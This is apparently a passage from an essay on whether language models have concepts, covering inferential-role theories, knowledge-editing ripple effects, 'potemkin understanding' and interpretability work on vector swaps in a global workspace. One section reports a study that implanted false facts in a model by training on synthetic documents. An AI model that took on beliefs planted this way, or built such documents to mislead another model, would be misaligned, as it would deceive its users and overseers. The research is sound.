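$$p,\ q \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ and } q \qquad\quad p \text{ and } q \;\Rightarrow\; p \qquad\quad p \text{ and } q \;\Rightarrow\; q$$

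The condition for red also involves experience, because someone with that concept must be willing to judge that a thing is red when it looks red. A text-only model can't meet that part, but it could meet something like the condition for "and" if, for any two sentences, it treated each one as following from the two joined by "and".

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody can say which inferences count. If they all did, a person who infers from "she lives in France" that she pays high taxes would have a different concept of France from a person who doesn't, so the two couldn't even disagree about French taxes. No two thinkers would share a concept, because no two agree about everything. A language model would get a new concept of France each time further training changed one of its conclusions about the country.

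If only some inferences count, we need a way to pick them out. The traditional answer is that the ones that count hold by meaning alone, like the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But W. V. Quine argued that there is no clear line between these and inferences that depend on facts about the world.

Brandom accepts that people's inferences differ, but he thinks they can communicate as long as each keeps track of what the other is committed to. Other philosophers say two people's concepts only have to be similar, with most of their inferences in common. Fodor and Lepore answer that this assumes what it should explain, because to count the inferences two people share about France, we already have to know that they mean the same by "Europe" and "tax".

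Peacocke's short lists avoid the problem for logical words, though even these lists are open to dispute. The logician Vann McGee published apparent counterexamples to the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p", but Timothy Williamson points out that McGee obviously understands the word "if". It is hard to think of any single inference that everyone with the concept of France must accept, since someone might have the concept and still believe that France is in Africa.

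Søgaard does not list the exact inferences a system must support. He holds that a system has the inferential part of meaning if it has a world model, which is a network of concepts joined by recognisable relations such as "is a kind of". The network has to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, though he admits there is no principled cut-off. He thinks it would be odd to deny that language models have this, since they are generally too small to have memorised all their training data. But he also allows that a database like WordNet can be a world model, and a database stores connections without drawing conclusions from them.

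When we test vectors, we can avoid most of the dispute by requiring only that a vector support some inferences, whichever ones the model has learned. Fodor and Lepore object to theories that use inferences to settle which concept a thinker has, and a France vector could stand for France because of its causes or its function. A model that places France in Africa should conclude that a woman who lives in France lives in Africa. The mistake would belong to the model's conception of France, in Shea's sense, and the inference would still count in favour of treating the vector as a concept.

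### Moving the Louvre

A model that continues "She lives in France, so she lives in" with "Europe" may have drawn an inference, or it may have stored the pair "France, Europe". Researchers can find out which by using knowledge editing to change a premise, then checking whether the conclusion changes too. One such edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin.

One existing set of edits moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Since those cities are in the same time zone, Tokyo makes a better example. A model that had taken in the move should change some of its other answers and keep the rest:

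| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Tokyo |
| In which country is it? | France | Japan |
| What time is it there at noon in London in January? | 1 p.m. | 9 p.m. |
| In which city is the *Mona Lisa*? | Paris | Tokyo |
| Who designed the museum's glass pyramid? | I. M. Pei | I. M. Pei |

The new country follows because location is transitive. If the Louvre is in Tokyo and Tokyo is in Japan, then the Louvre is in Japan. If the model had stored "Louvre, France" as a separate fact, the edit would leave that fact in place, and the model would put the museum in both Tokyo and France.

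Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Earlier tests had mostly checked that the model gave the edited fact when the question was reworded and that unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues added questions about facts up to two steps away. Some concern logical consequences, such as the country in our example. Others combine the edited fact with another, as the questions about the time and the *Mona Lisa* do. A third kind checks that facts like the pyramid's designer stay the same.

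They built about 4,000 edits from the Wikidata database, half of them recent facts and half invented falsehoods. They applied three editing methods, including Meng and colleagues', to models with up to 20 billion parameters. To make the test fair, they counted only edits that had worked and only questions the model could answer correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%.

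The edits carried over to other names for the same thing with at least 86.8% accuracy. Accuracy on logical consequences was much lower. After edits to GPT-J by Meng and colleagues' method, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because so many other facts depend on them. Another possible reason is that many texts state that the Louvre is in France, so a model may learn the country directly instead of inferring it from the city.

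Separate storage can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the models would mostly have given the old answers. In a sample of 200 failures from an edited LLaMA model, only 20.5% were old answers. In 45% the model avoided the question with words like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. The edits seem to have damaged some of what the model knew about the subject and left some unchanged.

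The same models did better when the researchers left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". LLaMA's average accuracy was 29 points higher this way than with Meng and colleagues' method. So LLaMA could draw many of the conclusions when the premise was in the prompt, much as GPT-4 could reverse a fact given there. The low scores after editing are therefore weak evidence that a model can't make the inference. Even with the fact in the prompt, however, GPT-3 got only 31% of the logical consequences right for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer.

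### Edits that go deeper

How a model learns a false fact greatly affects what it does with it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a newer technique for editing weights directly, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted.

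The researchers then gave the model tasks that depend on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens get. The model usually followed the false fact when it came from the prompt or the documents, but not when it came from the direct edit. When the researchers told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, the prompt lost much of its effect, while the documents kept most of theirs except on some of the most obviously false facts.

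This looks like a stored premise that supports many conclusions. But another model wrote the documents from a detailed description that already included possible consequences of the false fact, so some of Llama's conclusions may have come directly from the documents rather than from inference. That seems less likely for remote consequences. For example, one model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square changed its estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars.

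A premise can also be available for one inference and not for another. The model used the same false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

More recent results for direct editing don't change the conclusion much. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied Cohen and colleagues' test to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Two of these models got 33% and 50% of the logical consequences right, but the comparison uses only nine facts for one model and eight for the other.

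We also can't assume that every related change after an edit is an inference. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses "ripple effects" to mean unintended changes, which may occur because the model represents two facts with similar vectors. If moving the Louvre to Tokyo also gave its pyramid a Japanese architect, the edit would have spread by association rather than inference. The last row of the table therefore matters as much as the others.

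### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

When researchers asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

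Their explanation starts from why exams work for people. Suppose a student thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. The student will define, write and judge haikus by the same wrong rule, so one good question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

To make this precise, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept give 1 to every correct use of it and 0 to every incorrect one, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might have,

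$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

So a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A model that answers them all correctly but still misinterprets the concept has potemkin understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the overall rates were:

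| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row has different numbers because the researchers doubled the error rate for classification, so that guessing would score 1.

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands a concept either, and the models' failures are less unusual than they seem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same test. The post also questions the test material for psychological biases, which came from 40 Reddit posts that experts had labelled.

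Some of the tasks need skills that defining the concept doesn't. For example, many people can define a sonnet but can't write one that scans. This explains failures at classification less well, because there the models only had to judge examples. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a harder keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that met it did only modestly better on further examples.

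In another test, each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified its output as one or the other. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was inconsistent less than 2% of the time. But greater consistency didn't always come with greater accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was inconsistent less often than DeepSeek-V3 but made more mistakes in the editing task.

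All of these models are old, so the rates may not describe current ones. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) reports a different pattern in 16 models that process images. The models had to learn a visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples. Even when they received correct descriptions in place of the pictures, ten of them scored only between 0.46 and 0.69. But when the experimenters stated the rule, all except one scored at least 0.98. This test differs from the earlier one because rules about listed attributes are much easier to apply than the sunk cost fallacy. Still, it shows that being able to state a rule and failing to use it don't always go together.

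### From a wrong answer to a vector

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. They infer this from the models' answers, without examining activations, and the same answers could arise in other ways. Suppose a model defines "haiku" correctly and then accepts a poem whose middle line has eight syllables. It might use one vector for the definition and an unrelated one for the judgement, as their conclusion suggests. It might also use the same vector both times but miscount the syllables, in which case it is wrong about the poem rather than about what a haiku is. Or it might represent both the rule and the syllable count correctly, but later layers might not use them to produce the answer.

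We could conclude that the model has no single representation of haikus only if it used unrelated vectors to define a haiku and to judge the poem. We could check for a miscount by putting the number of syllables in the prompt, just as the visual experiment replaced pictures with correct descriptions. If the model then rejected the poem, its concept of a haiku wasn't at fault. If it still accepted the poem, we could check whether the vector that was active during the definition was also active during the judgement. If it was, strengthening it to a normal level might correct the answer.

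A single failure is therefore weak evidence about a vector. Many failures, on tasks where the model has all the other information it needs, would be much stronger. They would suggest that the vector helps the model recite the definition and do little else, like the parrot's "red".

### From birds to robins

*TAXI* (2024) uses model editing to test whether things inherit the properties of their category. If we edit a model to classify a pit bull as a cat, it should stop predicting that a pit bull barks. An edit can go wrong for many reasons, but we can avoid these problems by using a property that is new to the model.

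Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Since "daxable" is an invented word, the models couldn't have stored the answer. The questions covered 44 categories, with as many non-members as members. Half of the non-members resembled the category, as a bee resembles a bird.

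The models answered correctly between 79% and 90% of the time. They usually favoured "no" when the property had changed between premise and question, so they weren't just responding to the pair of nouns. But they were also more likely to extend a property to things that resembled the category, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on people's judgements. People show a similar tendency. In an experiment by Steven Sloman, participants were more confident that robins share a property of birds than that penguins do, although they agreed that both are birds.

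To find out how the models did this, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a part of the activations that represents whether one thing is a kind of another:

1. They took pairs of prompts, such as one about birds and robins and one about birds and orchids.
2. They trained a rotation of the activation space, so that some of the rotated coordinates would carry the answer to "is the second a kind of the first?"
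3. They copied those coordinates from the robin prompt into the orchid prompt and checked whether the model now favoured "yes".

At the best location, the models gave the expected answer for 80–90% of new pairs. The method did worse when the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with irrelevant words, so the trained rotation couldn't produce just any result.

They then tested it on pairs for which category and similarity would lead to opposite inferences, such as a bird that is unlike most birds, or a bee, which is somewhat like a bird but isn't one. With similarity based on people's judgements, accuracy fell to 63–67%. The part of the activations that affects these inferences therefore seems to mix being a kind of bird with being like a bird. But some of the fall may have occurred simply because the researchers compared the results with an ideal reasoner that ignores similarity, whereas the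 models take similarity into account even when nobody intervenes.

### Bears, all bears and some bears

It isn't obvious that the models should have ignored similarity. Unlike "all birds are daxable", the statement "birds are daxable" is generic and allows exceptions, as "birds fly" does. A penguin is a more likely exception than a robin.

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested whether models' responses reflect this difference. They repeated an experiment by Susan Gelman and colleagues, who told adults and children aged four and over that "bears", "all bears" or "some bears" have a new property. Both groups were most willing to extend the property to a particular bear after "all bears", less willing after "bears" and least willing after "some bears".

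The original experiment used pictures, so Padmanabhan and colleagues chose models that process images as well as text. They first checked whether each of ten models could identify the animals and objects in the pictures and answer simple questions about "all" and "some". Many models, when told that all 20 blocks on a table were red, tended to deny that all of the blocks were red. Only two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did well enough to continue.

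Both showed the same order as people, whether the question was about a bear in a picture or "my bear". After generic statements, they extended the property less for objects than for animals. This fits how people use generic statements, which are mostly about animals.

The order of the answers could have come from the words "all" and "some" themselves, so the researchers added statements that expressed similar meanings in different words: "every bear", "certain bears" and "a bear". They recorded the larger model's activation vector at the end of each statement, with no question after it, and plotted these vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. In the early layers, the different kinds of statement were mixed together. They began to group by meaning at layer 13 of 36. The grouping was clearest in layer 18, where "every bear" was grouped with "all bears", and "a bear" with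 "bears". The separation between the groups shrank in later layers.

Padmanabhan and colleagues say they haven't shown that these vectors cause the model's answers. A plot of two directions can also leave out information that the model uses. They could test for a causal role by swapping the part of the vectors that separates "all" from "some" and checking whether the model becomes less likely to answer that my bear is daxable.

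These vectors would in any case supply only half of the inference, because they concern how far a property extends, not what counts as a bear. To get from "all bears are daxable" to "my bear is daxable", a model also has to treat my bear as one of the bears. The coordinates Rodriguez and colleagues found do a similar job. They affected the models' answers but didn't fully separate belonging to a category from resembling it.

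## Being available to many different tasks

The coordinates that help a model decide whether a robin is a kind of bird may be useless for any other question about robins. To be available to many tasks, a representation has to be something the model can pass to whatever operation the task needs, such as recalling a capital, translating a name or comparing two countries. If $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ are the operations a model can perform on a country, then

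$$f_1(v_{\text{France}}),\quad f_2(v_{\text{France}}),\quad \ldots,\quad f_n(v_{\text{France}})$$

should all take the same vector as their input, and putting $v_{\text{China}}$ in its place should change every answer to the one for China.

Being available to many tasks requires more than stability. A vector for France could be the same in English and Chinese and still be used only to look up capitals. A model with one France vector for capitals and an unrelated one for languages could answer both kinds of question, but it would need a third vector for the next kind. Nobody knows in advance what they will need a concept for, so a concept that works for only one task isn't much use in thinking.

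### Labels in working memory

Shea builds availability into his account of concepts. He describes a concept as a label in working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Machery explains that such a label combines with other labels to form structured thoughts, as words form sentences, and also gives access to specialised stores of information, including mental images, motor skills, maps of places and ordinary beliefs.

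In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher gives the example of lavender. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, she can infer that some plants are purple, using only the labels. To decide whether to plant lavender by her front door, she imagines how it would look and how the bees would sound, and recalls that it grows well in south-facing spots. She decides directly from the imagined scene, without first turning it into premises. Shea calls concepts "plug and play devices" because they can plug into specialised systems and set off simulations like this one.

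Fisher argues that language models fail this test:

1. To have concepts in Shea's sense, a system must be able to plug them into specialised systems and run simulations there.
2. A language model can't see, smell or pick lavender, so it can't simulate doing so.
3. It also seems to have no long-term store of knowledge about lavender, because it generates a new continuation for each prompt.
4. Therefore, language models don't have concepts in this sense.

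The third step is the weakest. A model can compute each reply from scratch and still draw on a store of information, and Meng and colleagues' edits of the Eiffel Tower's location are evidence that the model's weights hold such a store. The second step is hard to deny for a model that processes only text, but it rules out only simulations that involve the senses or the body. In *Author's Reply to Commentaries*, Shea wonders whether a model that has learned which colours resemble which might have a specialised colour space in which it could run simulations.

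His main reply concerns the first step. He agrees that current chatbots don't combine reasoning and simulation as people do, but because he allows several definitions of "concept", he doesn't require this combination for having a concept. He thinks it instead explains how people cope with the frame problem. Almost anything we know could bear on a decision, and we can't check all of it. Imagining lavender by the door brings the bees to mind without a search through everything we know about insects. Machery objects that we would have to imagine the scene in a relevant way, which seems to require already knowing what is relevant.

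Machery raises another problem that matters more for vectors. Shea thinks that reasoning depends on the form of our thoughts, so the mind should recognise a concept by its vehicle. But he also identifies concepts by the stores they connect to, which would let the vehicle vary. One answer, which Shea suggested to Machery, is that the vehicle stays the same within an episode of reasoning. A language model would meet this condition if it used the same vector for a concept at every step of working through a prompt. Fisher leaves open whether language models can reason abstractly, because she considers their inner workings a black box, but experiments can test for such a vector.

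### The Jacobian lens

The France and China vectors in the opening experiment came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory of the brain that goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to this theory, many specialised processes run side by side, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call this function global availability in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They also think the theory explains consciousness, but a model could have something with this function whether or not it is conscious.

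In people, information in the workspace can also reach speech. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s\leq u}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial r_u}{\partial h_s}$$

Here $h_s$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $r_u$ is the final residual stream at position $u$, which is either $s$ or a later position. The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, which gives how much each number in $r_u$ changes when a number in $h_s$ changes slightly. The mean is over positions and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the fixed matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, gives a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" is the J-lens vector for France at that layer.

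The averaging matters because a direction can have an effect in one context that it doesn't have in others. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in each of four contexts. The push also raises the score of "Paris" by 1, but only in the one that asks for a capital. A researcher who looked at that context alone would call this a "Paris" direction. Averaged over all four contexts, the push raises "France" by 0.5 and "Paris" by 0.25, so the direction looks more like one for France.

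Researchers can use the lens to read an activation, by ranking all the words according to how strongly the activation disposes the model to say them. They can also use it to exchange two concepts. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the France and China vectors. The amounts of the two vectors in an activation $h$ are $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the exchange is

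$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Say France is (1, 0, 0), China is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (6.6, 0.8, 4). The inner product with China is 4.6, which makes China look fairly active, but most of that comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and gives amounts of 6 for France and 1 for China. After the swap, the activation is (4.6, 4.8, 4), which contains 1 of France and 6 of China. The third number hasn't changed.

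There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in the residual stream, so almost any activation can be written as a sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any one point in the text. Its contents are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers and become predictions of the next word in the last few. The experiments mainly concern the layers in between.

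### One swap, several questions

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, swapping one pair of vectors should change at most one kind of answer. The paper adds a fourth question, about the country's currency, to the three reported earlier. After the swap, the model also answered this one with the yuan.

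Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members and four questions, which makes 12 ordered pairs per question and 192 swaps in total. In 76 swaps, the right answer for the new member became the model's most probable answer. When the researchers doubled the size of the change, the number rose to 101. Doubling is a cruder intervention, though. In the example with amounts of 6 and 1, it would give −4 of France and 11 of China, which is more than the original amount of France.

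The total of 76 passes in 192 trials doesn't show how many vectors serve all four tasks. The trials consist of 48 pairs with four questions each. The total would be 76 if 19 pairs passed all four questions and the others passed none, but also if 28 pairs passed two questions and 20 passed one, in which case no vector would have served more than two tasks. France and China passed every question in the example, so vectors that serve all four tasks do exist. Counting the pairs that passed all four questions would show how common these vectors are.

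Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. Number words may do badly because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them inside something like the J-space but along directions that don't match the vectors for words like "four". The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

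The weights give some independent evidence of availability. The next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplifies the outputs of single neurons in the previous MLP layer. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space contents to later positions. Switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected word from 54% to 9%, though it changed the most probable next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. A strongly amplified vector could still feed only one operation, so these results support the evidence from the swaps but can't replace it.

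Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to write *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. In it, he gives a reason to expect such vectors. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball and Chicago before it is clear whether either will be needed. If many circuits produce "basketball" and many others use it, they all have to use the same direction, much as programs that share data have to use the same format. If only one circuit uses what another produces, the two can use a private direction. A researcher could find that direction and label it "basketball", but it wouldn't be available to other circuits.

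### Spiders, ants and the answer in disguise

The questions about France include the country's name, but in a two-step question the model has to work out the subject before it can answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it first has to identify the spider, although "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. When they replaced its vector with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

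They then used 50 two-step questions and chose each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap produced the correct answer for the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the spider and ant vectors took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers "8" and "6" directly, by a median of about 17%. If the animal swap worked only because the spider vector overlapped with the one for "8" and the ant vector with the one for "6", it would partly be swapping the answers, and both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

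Nanda considers a subtler version of this objection. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France. It could work out in parallel that champagne is associated with Frenchness and that the answer should be a capital, then add the two. If Frenchness is (1, 0) and being a capital is (0, 1), their sum (1, 1) would be Paris. Swapping France for China would then replace Frenchness with Chineseness and give Beijing, even though the model had taken only one step.

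Nanda thinks this is unlikely. If France and Paris both owed their effect to Frenchness, swapping either should work equally well, but swapping the intermediate worked better in the relevant layers. However, when he repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so Frenchness could still explain the effect on those prompts.

Arithmetic is harder to explain by addition of this kind. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens readout showed 21 first, then 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. Vectors made from average differences in activations, without the J-lens, picked out the same bands of layers, so this order isn't an artefact of the lens.

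The swaps also changed the model's plans. A model that had begun a couplet about a soldier marching "into the night" was planning to rhyme it with "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the vector influenced a word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This is another sign that the vector is independent of particular stimuli, as Camp asks.

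These cases are more directly relevant to concepts than the question about the capital of France. A vector that only retrieves "Paris" in response to the word "France" can't help with the champagne question, where the model has to identify the country and then use it in the next step. If the same vector can be both the result of one step and the input to another, it serves some of the functions that Shea assigns to a label in working memory.

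### Spanish that the swap leaves alone

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks in which the J-space makes no difference. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without stating the language, and exchanged the J-lens vector for the language with another one while the model read the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Before | After |
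|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence in the passage | yes | yes |

The pattern was much the same across eight passages. The J-lens readout contained the name of the language about equally often in every task, so reading the vector off the activations wouldn't have shown which tasks depended on it.

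The contrast is weaker because the researchers made the swap only at the positions of the question, not in the passage. While continuing the passage, the model can still attend to the Spanish text, where the Spanish vector was still in place. The result therefore shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the J-lens vector at the question. It may still depend on the same vector elsewhere.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every position. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains so that they can break lines at a regular width. When the model only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked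 what letter the number began with, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model thus represents line length in one form for breaking lines and can convert it to another when a question requires it.

Of the experiments, the one with line breaks comes closest to the interface that Shea describes. A specialised process keeps a count, and the J-space makes the count available for a report or a further step. But Shea's concepts can also set specialised processes to work, as when thinking "lavender by the door" gets the visual system to work on a new scene. In the line-break experiment, the number in the J-space had no influence on the process that breaks lines, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model can use a label to run that process offline.

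The France vector could carry the right information and control the model's behaviour without being available to many different tasks. A probe would detect a direction that kept a model writing in French, and steering with it would probably work. But if the model couldn't use that direction to name the language or recall an author who wrote in it, the direction would be more like a speaker's grasp of grammar than the concept of French.

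### Recall without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is needed for by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, since removing those would have disturbed the output directly. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

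Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space. It is safer to say that some one-step recall survives, because performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell below that of the smaller model Haiku 4.5. They attribute this to questions whose content the model has to infer. A trivia question often describes its subject without naming it, so answering it may take two steps. But TriviaQA also asks for a freely written answer, while the exam questions are multiple choice, and recognising a fact may be easier than producing it.

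It also seems odd that "the capital of France is" should be such a case, since swapping J-lens vectors changed the answer to that question. The two results are compatible if recall can use the J-space but doesn't have to. With "France" in the prompt, early layers can add "Paris" to the residual stream at that position before the J-space has much in it. This may be enough to produce "Paris" when the J-lens vector for France is missing. If a China vector is in its place, the two sources conflict, and the answer sometimes follows the China vector. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain some of the 116 swaps that failed.

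Nanda cautions that removing a J-lens vector probably removes only a fraction of the concept, because the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses. Recall might still work using what is left. But the same removal nearly abolished two-step reasoning, so recall and two-step reasoning must at least differ in how much they depend on these directions.

Another experiment separates retrieving a name from doing something else with it. Following a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache, the Anthropic team gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the France vector from early layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude was asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing the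 vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. The early vector seems to matter when the model has to use the concept of France to avoid naming it, but not when it only has to name it.

So it is risky to call a vector a concept just because it retrieves something. A researcher may find a vector that reliably brings up "Paris", but the model may have a direct route from the word "France" to the word "Paris" that never uses a shared representation of the country. If the vector belongs to that route, it could retrieve the capital every time and play no part in answering the champagne question. Retrieval doesn't rule out that the vector is a concept, either. To decide, a researcher has to insert the vector where the model would need an unspoken middle step and check whether the next step uses it.

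### The part of the vector that does the work

Most papers on concept vectors use mean-difference vectors, so their relation to the J-space matters. Gurnee and colleagues made such vectors with the "Tell me about" prompt and split each into a J-space part, which was the best approximation they could build from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. This corresponds to about a quarter of the vector's length, because variance is proportional to the square of length.

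They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to change its choice by swapping in each part separately, with the parts scaled to the same size. The table shows how often the new item was among the model's five most probable answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the mean-difference vector | 59% |
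| The remaining part | 5% |

Scaling both parts to the same length could exaggerate the effect of the J-space part, which is normally much shorter. However, when the researchers injected the parts and asked the model whether it noticed a thought, the remaining part produced few reports even at several times the strength. Its small effect on the swaps also disappeared when they held the relevant J-space activity fixed, so it had apparently worked only by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

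The comparison still favours the J-space to some extent, because J-lens vectors are by definition the ones that make the model more likely to say a word, and the test requires it to say one. Two-step questions are a fairer test because they involve intermediate answers the model doesn't say, such as China. The researchers made vectors for these answers from prompts that implied them in different ways. The J-space part of the vectors held 10–15% of the variance and redirected 61% of the model's final answers, while the rest redirected 28%. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, the rest redirected 6%.

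So a mean-difference vector for France may contain a representation that is available to many tasks, but most of the vector is something else, and it is unclear what. The rest could include facts about France, which would belong to the conception, or traces of how the prompt was phrased. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping, which suggests that at least some of the rest has little to do with France.

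Comparing whole vectors can therefore be misleading. Suppose that two mean-difference vectors for France, one from English prompts and one from Chinese prompts, have identical J-space parts that make up 6.5% of each vector's squared length, and that the remaining parts are perpendicular. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.065. Someone who looked only at that number would conclude that the vectors were unrelated, although the part that lets the model report and reason about France was the same in both. Two vectors could also be very similar overall but differ in their small J-space parts.

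### What the lens misses

A J-lens vector exists only for a word or piece of a word that is a single token. The lens shows "prompt injection" as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to guess that they belong together. Many concepts have no one-token name, and the lens could miss them even if the model made them just as widely available. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to build vectors for longer phrases but expect better methods are possible. Not finding a J-lens vector for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

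Finding a word in the readout isn't conclusive either, because the word may be part of a representation of something broader, such as animals or the sea, and not a thought about its own subject. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the vectors for such words may together represent one broader idea. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words the model had read were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. In lists of animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including ones it hadn't reached yet.

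The readout also leaves the binding problem open, since a list containing "France", "Belgium" and "invaded" doesn't show who invaded whom. The swaps establish that different operations can use the same vector, but most of them involve a single subject and a simple question, so they are much weaker evidence that the vector can take any role in a thought with several parts.

Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, although he expects some of the finer details won't carry over to other models. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring the insides of open models, also shows "spider" in the readout of a Qwen model answering the question about webs, but it doesn't reproduce the swap.

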